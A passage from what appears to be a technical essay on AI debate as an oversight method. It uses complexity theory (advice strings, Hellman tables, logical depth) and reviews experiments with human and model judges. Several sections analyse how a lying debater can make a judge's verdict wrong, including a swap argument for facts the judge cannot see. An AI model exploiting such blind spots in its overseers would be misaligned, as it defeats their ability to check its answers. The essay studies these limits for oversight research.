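| full table | 2⁶⁰ keys, 8.6 million terabytes | one lookup |

The chains miss some keys, and extra tables cover most of these. Hellman tested the method on a version of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) reduced from 56-bit keys to 1,024 possible keys. Twenty tables, each with ten chains of ten steps, covered 81.3% of the keys, close to the 80.7% he had predicted. For the full cipher, he estimated that a $4 million machine could find keys for about $10 each, compared with $5,000 by exhaustive search.

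These figures leave out most of the preparation, which takes about N steps. For N = 2⁶⁰, that is 36 years on the machine above, or two weeks on a thousand of them. The codebreaker does this work once for all values of y, and cryptographers disagree about whether to count it at all.

The definition of f determines every entry in Hellman's table, so the table adds no information about the world. Having it does not improve a codebreaker's understanding of the cipher. In the mapping used for the debate judge, running time represents reasoning and advice represents knowledge, but the advice here is the stored result of reasoning that a machine did earlier.

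Like any advice string, the table has to be ready before the question is known. Password systems exploit this by mixing a random string, called a salt, into each password before applying f, so the table would have to cover every possible salt. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026), in *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime*, cite attacks with precomputed tables as one reason salting became standard practice.

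Nobody knows whether Hellman's method is the best possible. Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that, up to logarithmic factors, the bits of advice S and the steps T must satisfy S × T ≥ N if the codebreaker can use f only by evaluating it. For N = 2⁶⁰, the bound would allow S and T to both be 2³⁰. Chains reach this bound if f never sends two numbers to the same value, because the chains then never merge. For functions in general, Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul are the first to match it, and only for tables at most modestly smaller than the full one. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan show that raising Yao's bound would also prove new lower bounds on circuits, which may explain why nobody has done it since 1990.

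Hellman's analysis assumes that f behaves like a random function. Amos Fiat and Moni Naor found a method that works for every f, with S³ × T = N³. With S = 2⁴⁰ bits of advice and N = 2⁶⁰, this formula gives T = 2⁶⁰ steps, no better than trying every key. *Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion*, by Golovnev, Guo and colleagues, improves on this when the advice is shorter than the running time, and its formula gives 2⁵⁰ steps in this case.

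These advice strings are all far too long for P/poly. For n-bit keys, N is 2ⁿ, and Hellman's balanced table has 2^(2n/3) entries. With advice of polynomial length, Yao's bound still requires almost 2ⁿ steps, and no known method saves substantial time with much less than √N bits of advice. The tradeoff is practical for 60-bit keys only because 2⁴⁰ entries fit on a few disks.

### Judges of fixed size

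The codebreaker's choices at N = 2⁶⁰ illustrate an objection to applying complexity classes to people at all. At any fixed size, a large enough table can replace all the reasoning. The difference between uniform and nonuniform computation also disappears, because a single finite program can contain the advice for the first thousand input lengths.

Commenters raised this objection under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger's comparison of oversight proposals, which assumes that a human can solve exactly the problems in P. One commenter said he can decide whether any logical formula with fewer than ten clauses is satisfiable, although the general problem is NP-complete, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that is in P. He argued that complexity classes limit how resource use grows with input size, whereas people have fixed resources. Another commenter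 described an algorithm that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It runs in constant time because the proof is part of its text.

Theorems about P/poly and PSPACE/poly don't limit what a judge can do if she will never see a question longer than 500 bits. But several of the results behind those theorems hold at each particular size. For example, the counting argument shows that a million bits of advice are too few to specify most functions on 20-bit questions. Likewise, the 2% error in Raz's protocol applies to a single handbook of a particular size.

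However, nearly all the results that still hold at a fixed size are about information. For time, theorists have proved little more than a lower bound of about 5n gates for a problem in NP. So if we model a real chemist and a real chess amateur at their actual sizes, we can prove that the chemist needs a long handbook for patternless facts, but we can only presume that the amateur needs a long time.

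Growth still matters when the questions get longer, as they do if AI systems take on larger tasks. If the codebreaker's keys grow from 60 to 90 bits, Hellman's table and his running time each grow from 2⁴⁰ to 2⁶⁰, a millionfold. A judge who relies on stored answers can therefore handle questions of one size easily but be unable to handle slightly larger ones. A scaling law predicts this even though it doesn't determine how much storage or time either size requires.

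A judge can have the facts and the time to answer a question but lack the method, as a commenter's wind turbine example shows. Suppose nobody has a good program for estimating a turbine's efficiency, and a general AI system writes one. The calculation was always feasible, but nobody had programmed it. In the formal model, this missing method counts as advice or as part of the judge's program, along with boiling points and lists of controlled compounds.

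For inputs of a fixed size, a judge can trade stored knowledge against reasoning time. Much human expertise probably combines the two. A chess master who recognises a won endgame at a glance is presumably drawing on calculations that she, or whoever wrote her textbooks, did years ago.

### Raw information and stored work

Suppose that a judge receives one of three handbooks. Each lists 10,000 yes/no answers, one for each question length n:

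- whether a coin landed heads on its n-th toss
- whether the first player can force a win from the opening position of some board game on an n × n board, with a polynomial limit on the number of moves
- whether the n-th pair of a program and an input halts

Each handbook contains one bit of advice per input length, and the judge uses all the handbooks the same way, by looking up that bit. To tell the handbooks apart, we need a measure of information that does not depend on how it is written.

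The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written C(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Changing the programming language changes C(x) by at most a constant. For the coin tosses, C is almost certainly close to 10,000 bits, by the same counting argument that limits advice strings. For the board game, a short program can contain the rules and search through all lines of play. For the halting problem, a short program needs only the 14-bit count of pairs that halt, as in the compact version of the questions.

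By this measure, the coin handbook holds about 10,000 bits of information and the other two hold very little. But all three save the judge the work of finding the answers, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure because it ignores how long a program runs.

Charles Bennett's logical depth takes the running time into account. For a tolerance of s bits,

depthₛ(x) = the smallest t such that some program with fewer than C(x) + s bits prints x within t steps.

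A string is deep if every short program that prints it takes a long time to run. Programs up to s bits longer than the shortest count as short, because a slightly longer program might be much faster. With s = 100, the coin tosses are shallow, because a program that contains them and prints them is almost as short as any other. The board-game answers are deep, provided that they follow no simple pattern and no quick short program exists. A program that contains them exceeds the limit by thousands of bits, and the short program has to compute them by searching.

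The abstract of Bennett's 1988 paper, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), describes a random sequence, a sequence of zeros, a gas and a perfect crystal as trivial, and the human body as containing evidence of a long causal history. Bennett also proved a "slow-growth law": no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with small probability. A deep handbook therefore takes a long time to produce from shallow materials, and a judge in a hurry cannot write one herself.

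*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses chess endgame tables as its example of something easy to describe but laborious to generate. It extends Bennett's definition to a system that already stores some information, defining the least work the system needs for a task when it may receive at most a given number of extra bits. This definition fits a judge with a handbook well. Hellman's formula is an upper bound of the same kind, since it gives a sufficient number of steps for each amount of storage.

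### Two strings with the same answers

Bennett observed that the infinite sequence of answers to the halting problem is deep. Another sequence encodes the same answers but is shallow.

A computer can read its program one bit at a time, tossing a coin for each bit, until it has a complete program, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Gregory Chaitin defined Ω (omega) as the probability that such a computer eventually halts. A program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so Ω is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs that halt.

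Suppose the only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, and that 0 and 110 halt. Then Ω = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, which is 0.101 in binary. Someone who knows only Ω can find out which programs halt by running all four in parallel. Once 0 and 110 have halted, the probabilities of the halted programs add up to 5/8. If either of the others ever halted, the total would exceed Ω, so she knows they run forever.

The same method works for a real computer. With the first 100 bits of Ω, we can run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that halt until the total reaches the value given by those bits. After that, no other program of up to 100 bits can halt, because it would add at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and push the total above Ω. The 100 bits therefore determine every entry in a complete list of answers, which would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries, one for each string of up to 100 bits.

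No program much shorter than 100 bits can produce those 100 bits of Ω. Once we know which programs of up to 100 bits halt, we can collect their outputs and print the first string that is missing. That string needs a program of more than 100 bits. If a much shorter program could produce the bits of Ω, adding these few instructions would give a program of fewer than 100 bits for the string, a contradiction. So the bits of Ω are as incompressible as coin tosses, up to a constant, and like all such strings they are shallow, as Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues note in *Computational Depth*.

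We can quickly find the first n bits of Ω from the long list by binary search, using n lookups. At each step we check whether the running total ever exceeds a given n-bit fraction. This is a question about whether a program halts, so the list contains the answer, provided it covers programs slightly longer than n bits. Going from Ω to the list takes longer than any computable function of n, because a computable limit on the waiting time would let a program solve the halting problem.

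Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz prove in *Computational Depth and Reducibility* that every weakly useful sequence is deep in a strong sense. A sequence is weakly useful if consulting it makes it possible to solve a non-negligible share of all decidable problems within some computable time limit. Random sequences are not deep in this sense, so Ω, which is random, is not weakly useful, even though it determines the answer to every halting question.

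This changes how we should read the unary halting problem, which has served as the standard example of knowledge that reasoning cannot supply. A short program can compute all 10,000 bits of the halting handbook from only 14 bits of raw information, in Kolmogorov's sense. The rest of the handbook is stored computation, though nobody could have done that computation without the 14 bits. Nearly every bit of the coin handbook is raw information, but P/poly treats the two problems alike.

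### Depth measured per question

Bennett's measure of depth counts the time taken to print the whole string, but a judge never needs the whole string. The codebreaker's full table for N = 2⁶⁰ has 2⁶⁰ entries and takes one step per entry to compute, so computing it takes hardly longer than printing it. The table is therefore barely deep by Bennett's measure, even though it saves her 2⁶⁰ steps on each question.

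Antunes, who wrote *Computational Depth* with Lance Fortnow, Dieter van Melkebeek and N. V. Vinodchandran, begins from a simpler idea than Bennett's. Depth becomes the difference between two description lengths, one for a reader in a hurry and one for a reader with unlimited time. In the basic version,

depth of x for time t = Kᵗ(x) − K(x),

where K is a variant of Kolmogorov complexity and Kᵗ allows only programs that finish within t steps. The result is a number of bits rather than a number of steps.

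Antunes and colleagues prove that very deep strings are plentiful in absolute terms. Among strings of 1,000 bits, more than half have no program of up to 998 bits that prints them within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. A reader with no time limit can reconstruct any of the first 2⁵⁰⁰ of these, in alphabetical order, from its position in that order, which takes about 500 bits. A reader limited to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps needs at least 999 bits, and the difference of about 500 bits is stored work.

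For a list x of answers, the time limit applies to each answer instead of the whole list. A description consists of a program p and a stored string r. Given the number i of a question, p can jump to any part of r and has t steps to produce the i-th answer. Cᵗ(x) is the smallest total length of p and r that works for every i, and the depth of the list is Cᵗ(x) − C(x).

If x lists the answers to all questions of up to n bits, it has about 2ⁿ⁺¹ entries, so a limit of (log |x|)ᵏ steps, where |x| is the length of x, is about nᵏ. So p is a polynomial-time judge, r is her advice string and i is her question. The length of the shortest handbook that lets her answer quickly is therefore the raw information in the answers plus their depth. This comes closer than any other measure here to splitting a handbook into what the judge did not know and what she had no time to work out.

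A problem is shallow if there is some k such that, for all but finitely many beginnings of its list, the depth stays below nᵏ, with the same k in the time limit. Antunes and colleagues prove that a decidable problem is in P/poly exactly when it is shallow. A program that decides the problem can print the whole list, so C(x) is at most about n bits. Nearly all of any longer handbook must then be depth, so the problem is shallow exactly when a polynomial-length handbook exists.

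For a decidable problem, then, all but about n bits of the advice counts as stored work. The halting problem, with its questions written in the usual compact form, is deep in this sense. Its list of answers can also be described in about n bits, but polynomial-length advice cannot be enough to solve it, because such advice would then be enough for every decidable problem, including comparing search patterns.

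Their main theorem about shallow sets is more surprising because it covers oracles too large for any handbook. Suppose a polynomial-time judge decides a problem B by querying an oracle A. If B is decidable and A is shallow, then B is in P/poly. Sparse sets are shallow, and a set chosen by tossing a fair coin for each string is also shallow with probability one. No handbook of polynomial length can reproduce such a random set, but a handbook of that length can replace it as an oracle for any decidable problem the judge solves by querying it.

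The proof shows that the particular oracle hardly matters.

1. The judge can ask only about strings up to some polynomial length. Let ℓ be the length of the shortest quick description of A's answers up to that length. Since A is shallow, even a patient reader needs a description only polynomially shorter than ℓ.
2. Call a description of length ℓ good if the answers it produces make the judge decide every n-bit question of B correctly. A's own description is good.
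3. Because B is decidable, a program can list all the good descriptions. If there were few of them, a reader could identify A's by its position in the list, which would take far fewer than ℓ bits. By step 1 this is impossible, so at least one in 2^(nᶜ) of all strings of length ℓ is good, for some constant c.
4. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson built a generator that stretches a seed of polynomial length into an exponentially long string that looks random to simple circuits. A simple circuit can recognise good descriptions, so some seed must produce one.

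The judge's advice is the seed, from which she computes any bit of the good description as she needs it. Many strings work, as in the proof that BPP lies inside P/poly, so many that a short seed can generate one of them.

Applied to an oracle for human judgement, the theorem implies that a panel that decided each question by a fair coin toss could not help a judge with any decidable problem outside P/poly. This may not hold for every kind of noise, because Antunes and colleagues left open whether a random set stays shallow when each string is included with some probability other than one half, as with raters who reject one case in ten at random.

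### Why nobody can measure it

Depth separates stored work from raw information in principle, but no procedure can carry out the separation, because the complexity C(x) is not computable. If a program could compute it, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be only a few thousand bits long, so the string's complexity would be far below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

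A short program that prints the handbook proves that the handbook holds little raw information, but until someone finds one, we cannot tell. For example, a million bits that a cipher generated from a 128-bit key look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. We can compute the time-bounded version Cᵗ by trying every program for t steps, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, and Cᵗ is only one of the two quantities whose difference we want. Antunes and colleagues remark that deep strings are hard to identify.

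Depth also depends on what the judge starts with. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) makes this explicit for logical reasoning by measuring how many successive inferences separate a conclusion from a fixed set of premises. It proves that, under its assumptions, this number matches Bennett's depth relative to the premises, up to a constant factor. A table of boiling points may be stored computation for a chemist who knows the relevant physics, but some of the same table is information for a chemist who does not.

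The weights of a judge model raise the same difficulty. They come from a long computation on a body of text that is usually much longer than the weights. Given that text, the weights have a short description (the training program and its random seed) and are probably deep. Without it, the shortest description may be the weights themselves, in which case they would count as raw information.

The judge could not work out whom she has to trust from depth alone, even if she could measure it perfectly. The board-game handbook and the halting handbook both consist almost entirely of stored work, but an untrusted expert can safely teach her only the board-game handbook, because its search fits in polynomial memory. No computable limit on memory covers the work of deriving the halting handbook, even if she already has the 14 trusted bits.

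## How a judge comes by its knowledge, and what happens when it is wrong

The definition of P/poly requires only that a good advice string exist for each question length. Nobody has to do the work of finding the string, and the judge can trust every bit of it. A chemist, by contrast, spent years learning the results of experiments that other chemists ran, and some of what she learned is false.

### A collision that nobody knows

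When cryptographers tried to define a secure hash function, they had to deal with the difference between a string existing and somebody having it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string that serves as the text's fingerprint. The widely used SHA-512 produces 512 bits. A collision is a pair of different texts with the same fingerprint, and anyone who finds one can cheat a system that compares fingerprints instead of texts.

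SHA-512 must have collisions, because there are 2⁵¹³ − 1 strings of at most 512 bits and only 2⁵¹² fingerprints. A short program that contains two colliding strings and prints them finishes at once, so some efficient program does output a collision. Users are safe because nobody knows which strings to put in the program. According to the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance*, calling the function collision-resistant means that "no human being knows the algorithm".

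Theorists usually avoid the problem by defining security for a large family of hash functions, from which a random, publicly announced key selects one. A short program cannot store a collision for every key. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, objects that this does not describe the functions people use. The US standards agency NIST published SHA-1, an older hash function, as one fixed function and never indicated that it was chosen at random from a family.

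Rogaway keeps the single function and changes what the theorems claim. He distinguishes three ways to state that a protocol is as safe as its hash function:

- Existence: if there is an efficient program that breaks the protocol, there is one that finds collisions.
- Knowledge: if you know a program that breaks the protocol, you know one that finds collisions.
- Possession: if you possess some means of breaking the protocol, you possess a means of finding collisions.

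The existence form is trivially true, because a program that outputs a collision exists whether or not there is an attack. To prove either of the other forms, a theorist has to give an explicit procedure that turns an attack into a collision.

Suppose a bank signs long documents by signing their fingerprints. A forger collects the bank's signatures on documents of his choice and then produces a valid signature on a new document. If the new document has the same fingerprint as one the bank signed, the two documents are a collision. Otherwise the forger has signed a fingerprint that the bank never signed, so he has broken the signature scheme itself. Anyone who has the forger's program can run it to get the collision or the forged signature.

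Someone can have a means of doing a task without knowing how it works. Rogaway's examples are a sealed device, a large program, and "having a brain in your head that does some task well". The chemist's training is another example, since she can use it but cannot write it out.

Membership in P/poly is a claim of the existence form. The theorem that debate with public advice decides PSPACE/poly also holds in the knowledge form, because its proof shows how to build the debate judge from the program and the handbook. Anyone who has the handbook can therefore run the debate, but the proof does not show how to get the handbook.

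Rogaway also shows that the problem does not arise for uniform programs. Suppose the hash function takes its output length n as a parameter, and an attacker must use one program for all n. That program can store collisions for only finitely many lengths, so finding them for the rest may be hard. An attacker with advice needs only about 2n bits to store a collision for each length, so no such function is secure against it.

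### Free precomputation

Many cryptographic definitions allow the attacker any program of feasible size, including one that nobody could find. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange criticised this in 2013, using the standard elliptic curve P-256 as one example. Experts expect breaking a P-256 key to take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Bernstein and Lange gave strong evidence that a program exists that breaks a key in about 2⁸⁵ steps with a stored table of about 2⁸⁵ entries, by a method related to Hellman's chains. Building the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, far more than the direct attack. The usual definition counts the program's length and running time but not the work needed to find it, so by that definition P-256 falls far short of its advertised security. They stressed that users were in no danger and concluded that the definition was at fault.

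Cryptographers who defend the definition reply that it is a prudent worst case. Nobody knows what an intelligence agency has computed over the decades, so a designer should assume that the attacker already has the most useful string that fits on his disks. A system that is secure against this attacker is secure against every real one. The drawback is that the definition also classifies as insecure systems that nobody can attack.

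If we assume that a judge holds the best possible advice string, we overestimate the protection, just as we overestimate the danger when we assume that an attacker holds it. A proof that no handbook of a given length is enough therefore applies to every real judge with a handbook of that length, however she came by it. But a proof that some handbook is enough helps her only if somebody can find it.

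### Prior information that need not be true

Zero-knowledge proofs use an extra input differently. In the original definition, a proof is zero-knowledge if a polynomial-time program called the simulator, given only the question, can imitate the judge's conversation with the expert so well that no efficient test can tell the difference. Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren added an auxiliary input, a string z that represents whatever the judge knew beforehand. The judge and the simulator both receive z, and the simulator must succeed for every z.

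Suppose an expert ends each proof by sending a password for the question, which no efficient program can tell from coin tosses. He also reveals his witness to anyone who opens a conversation with the right password. One conversation teaches the judge nothing, since she could have tossed the coins herself. But she can open a second conversation with the password and get the witness. This proof can satisfy the original definition, which ignores what the judge already knows. It fails the new one, because her prior knowledge z could be the password, and the simulator would then have to produce the witness. Goldreich and Oren proved that under their new definition, zero-knowledge proofs run one after another remain zero-knowledge.

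Auxiliary input is broader than advice because it can depend on the question itself, not only on its length. It can include gossip, notes from earlier proofs, or mistakes. P/poly requires one good advice string for each input length, whereas Goldreich and Oren require a guarantee that holds for every auxiliary string, including those that contain false information.

### Advice that somebody can write

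We can bring advice closer to human knowledge by limiting how the judge gets it. As Goldreich and Meir noted, P/poly shrinks to P if a polynomial-time program has to write the advice. If any program may write it, however slow, the class is exactly the decidable problems in P/poly. Suppose a slow program decides the problem and f(n) bits of advice are enough. Another program can then go through all strings of up to f(n) bits, test each one on all 2ⁿ questions, and print the first that gives only correct answers. Conversely, if a program can write the advice, we can decide the problem by running that program and using its output.

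If a decidable problem has a handbook, somebody could in principle compute it, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation. With 20-bit questions and a 100-bit handbook, the search may have to test 2¹⁰⁰ strings on about a million questions each. For the unary halting problem, no algorithm can compute the handbook for every question length.

The chemist learned largely from examples, not by searching through all possible handbooks. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues defined a class for this kind of knowledge, called BPP/samp, in a 2021 paper on quantum machine learning. A problem belongs to it if there are two randomized polynomial-time programs that work as follows. The first draws random questions of length n. The second receives polynomially many of these with their correct answers, and must then answer any new question of that length correctly with probability at least 2/3.

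Examples can supply knowledge that no program can compute. If one coin toss decides the answer to every question of length n, a single labelled example of that length reveals it. Examples can also replace a table that has no pattern. Suppose the judge sees 4.1 million labelled examples drawn at random from the 1,048,576 reactions in the catalyst handbook. Any given reaction then has about a 2% chance of being missing from her examples. She can guess when it is missing, so she is right about 99% of the time.

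Other handbooks cannot be replaced in this way. Suppose a good cipher computes the answer to each question from the question and a secret 128-bit key. A judge who has the key as advice can answer everything. A judge who has only labelled examples can do no better than guess on a new question, however many examples she has time to read, unless she can break the cipher. So if secure ciphers exist, a very short text can convey what no feasible number of examples would teach. But anything a judge can feasibly learn from examples can also be given to her as advice of polynomial length, because BPP/samp lies inside P/poly. As with coin tosses, we can repeat the procedure until the error is tiny and then fix one set of examples that works for every question.

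Sampled advice still has to be true, since the definition assumes that every label is correct.

### A handbook chosen by plausibility and fit

Paul Christiano proposed a way of producing a handbook that nobody has to trust completely. Beth Barnes explains the method, now called imitative generalisation, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. It is meant for cases where an AI system has learned from more data than any person could study, and people want to judge its answers to questions unlike those in the data.

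In Barnes's example, people who know dogs but not the names of breeds have to label photographs. They have a labelled set D in which every husky stands on snow, and a new, unlabelled set in which some huskies stand on grass. A neural network trained on D might learn that a husky is whatever appears above a lot of white pixels, because this rule fits D perfectly, though a person would find it absurd.

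Imitative generalisation therefore searches for a text z, such as a set of instructions for recognising breeds, with the highest score

log Prior(z) + the sum, over all labelled examples (x, y) in D, of log P(y | x, z).

Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds the text z before seeing any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person gives label y for photo x if she assumes z is true. Suppose D has 20 photos and people judge three candidate texts as follows (the numbers are invented, and the logarithms are base 10).

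| Text z | Prior plausibility | Probability of the right label, per photo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1/100 | 0.9 | −2.9 |
| A husky is any dog in a photo whose lower half is white | 1/10,000 | 0.9 | −4.9 |
| A husky is a medium-sized dog | 1/10 | 0.5 | −7.0 |

The text about white pixels fits the data as well as the first text and loses only because people find it implausible. The vague text is the most plausible of the three, but it fits the data badly.

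People cannot rate every candidate text on every example, so models learn to imitate both kinds of rating. When the search ends, people use the winning text to label some of the new photos, and a model learns from those labels to label the rest. Each model handles only the kind of case it trained on, so the step from snow to grass relies on human judgement.

Barnes's z resembles an advice string, though Barnes does not make the comparison. Somebody fixes z before the new questions arrive, and the judge takes the same z as given for all of them. But z comes from data and a search, and it may be false. The score is evidence for z, and it is only as good as the data and people's sense of what is plausible.

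Finding z may be much harder than training a network in the ordinary way. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. A text containing everything a vision model has learned would be extremely long, and Barnes doubts that people could follow instructions about how proteins fold. She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. But the notes could be wrong. If a part that detects snow were labelled "husky", the network would score just as well on D, and a person could catch the mistake only by sensing that the network's structure did not match the label.

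If z is too long to read, Barnes hopes that amplification or debate can help. Two debaters could argue about what z implies for a photo and quote only the relevant lines. This is debate with public advice, so at best it shows what follows from z.

### When the string is false

The definition of P/poly puts no condition on what the judge's program does with a wrong advice string. The program may answer every question wrongly, and it need not detect that the string is wrong.

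The harm an error does depends on how the handbook stores its contents. If it lists one bit per reaction, a misprint spoils one answer. But if it gives a rule, such as "answer yes if the number of carbon atoms is odd", a misprint that changes "odd" to "even" makes every answer wrong. Compression saves space by using each part of the handbook to answer many questions, so an error in one part affects many answers.

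Debaters cannot repair such errors in the standard model, where the judge never revises her advice. We could let debaters challenge entries in the handbook, but this works only for entries the judge can check, like the verifiable advice in the section on untrusted experts.

A judge who is sometimes wrong can also mislead the systems that learn from her. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this as a learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They think AI systems are unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, and that their advantage over people will more likely come from having learned facts that people have not. Earlier theory assumes that the debaters know exactly what convinces the judge, but here they know only a set of possible judges that includes the real one. Questions arrive one at a time. For each question, one debater predicts the answer,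 both argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the correct answer.

In one example, the same question is debated repeatedly, and the first debater can open with either of two arguments. After the first argument, the judge reaches the correct answer whatever the opponent replies. After the second, the judge accepts whichever answer the reply supports. The debater begins with a random answer and a random argument and keeps both as long as he wins. If his opponent always concedes, then with probability 1/4 he starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, wins, and repeats the mistake forever. If his opponent always objects, he finds the right combination after at most 1.5 failures on average.

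Lechner and colleagues also analyse debaters who cooperate to predict as many answers correctly as possible. They define the debate learning dimension, which depends only on the set of possible judges and the debate length, and prove that it equals the number of wrong predictions the best deterministic strategy makes in the worst case. In another of their examples, opposed debaters can get half of all answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They conclude that training with cooperating models deserves more attention. But debate was designed for models that might not try to give the right answer, and cooperating debaters try to do so by definition.

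Wrong verdicts do disproportionate harm in this setting. Suppose every question has the same answer, and the two debaters don't know what it is. Each debater makes one of two arguments, so each question has four possible debates. The judge gives the right verdict after three of them and the wrong one after the fourth, and which debate misleads her changes unpredictably from question to question. Because most verdicts are right, cooperating debaters can work out the answer, and they make fewer than nine wrong predictions on average, however many questions follow.

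Now suppose that on 100 of the first 300 questions, chosen at random, the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters argue. On the other 200 she is misled about a quarter of the time. About 150 of the 300 verdicts are then wrong, so they are no more informative than coin tosses, and the debaters get about 150 predictions wrong.

More generally, for every d there is a set of possible judges for whom cooperating debaters need to make only d wrong predictions if every verdict is correct, but at least a constant times k × d if k verdicts are mistaken. A randomised strategy never needs more than 16 × k × d on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. The difference matters because the debaters can learn only from the verdicts.

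### Experiments on judges with prior beliefs

Unlike a judge in the formal model, a person can abandon a belief during a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested how often this happens with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge rated a claim as true or false, then read and questioned either two opposed AI debaters or a single AI adviser, and rated the claim again. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. All the AI systems were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

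Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges ended at 71.1% after debate and about 56% after a single adviser. Sceptical judges ended at 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and a single adviser argued against it, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

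We can learn less about false beliefs from these results than the design suggests. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%, so a judge's general view of the disease hardly affected how accurately she rated particular claims.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, linked general beliefs more closely to specific ones. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and pairs of specific statements that fit one or the other. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to think the US government only did exploratory research on them in the 1970s, when it actually restricted an existing market.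 The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each judge saw only one debate or spoke with one adviser.

| What the judge heard | General belief at the start | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two debaters | true | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| two debaters | false | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| one adviser | true | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| one adviser | false | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

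Of the 92 judges who read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which was statistically significant, but the gain among judges with false beliefs was not significant on its own. Those judges were still right less than half the time after the debate. The judges who read a debate also began with lower accuracy than those who heard a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. The adviser raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

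Pooling judges did not remove a shared error. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority vote. When most members had begun with a true general belief, 83.3% of the groups were right after the debate. When most had begun with a false one, 41.7% were right, up from 19.4%.

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges and wrote a true or false general belief into the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each task. This is very close to an advice string, since the text is the same for every question on a topic. Without such a text, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85.3% of the time before any debate. With a false text, it did so 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% after reading one. GPT-5.2 with a false text fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A false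 belief in the prompt overrode correct facts stored in the weights, and debate mostly failed to restore the right answers.

The prompt may exaggerate the effect. It told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some models may just have been playing the part. Another explanation, from Carro and colleagues, is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief she already holds. Debate did help model judges in an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues. The debaters in that experiment had read a text the judges could not see, so the judges began with no answer instead of a wrong one.

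## Facts about a single case

Suppose somebody asks the chemist whether a certain reactor went above 80 °C last Tuesday. The answer is in the plant's temperature log, which the debaters have read and she has not. Her handbook won't help her, and neither will an extra hour of thought. Judges often lack facts like this, which matter in only one case.

Advice cannot contain facts about a single case, because its writer finishes it before anyone asks the question. The question of whether the reactor ran hot on Tuesday has the same wording whatever the log contains. A judge who has only the question and the advice string therefore gives the same answer whether the reactor ran hot or cool, and she is wrong in one of the two cases.

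If we fix the whole history of the world, every question, including those about last Tuesday, has a single right answer. The definition of P/poly does not restrict when anyone learns the advice, but it does require the string to have polynomial length. If questions identify cases by 100-bit serial numbers, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible cases, and if the facts of one case give no clue to the next, the counting argument shows that about 2¹⁰⁰ bits of advice are needed. A list of the few thousand cases that actually come up would be short enough, but anyone writing it on Monday would need to know Tuesday's temperatures.

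### A question with a hidden part

We can model the reactor question by splitting the input into a pair (x, y), where x is the question and y is the record that settles it. The correct answer, "yes" or "no", is f(x, y). The debaters see both x and y. The judge sees x, her advice string and the debate. If she could read y too, the pair would be a longer question, and the theorem about debate with public advice would apply.

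*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses a similar model. The debaters observe the state of the world, and an experiment can narrow down which worlds are possible before the judge decides.

Now suppose two logs are possible. In one the reactor peaked at 84 °C, so the answer is "yes", and in the other it peaked at 76 °C, so the answer is "no". Alice argues for "yes", Bob argues for "no", and the judge cannot check anything they tell her about the log. Let A be the way an honest Alice would argue if the peak were 84 °C, and B the way an honest Bob would argue if it were 76 °C.

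- If the peak was 84 °C, Alice is right and argues as in A. Bob lies by arguing as in B.
- If the peak was 76 °C, Bob is right and argues as in B. Alice lies by arguing as in A.

In both cases A meets B, so the judge sees the same question, handbook and transcript. She therefore reaches the same verdict, which is wrong in one of the cases. If she or the debaters use randomness, she still answers "yes" with the same probability p in both cases. She errs with probability p when the peak was 76 °C and 1 − p when it was 84 °C, and one of these is at least 1/2.

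This swap argument works for debates of any length. It also works if the judge questions the debaters, because the liar answers as an honest debater would in the other case. Unlike the PSPACE limit on what debaters can convey, the argument does not depend on how long the judge can think.

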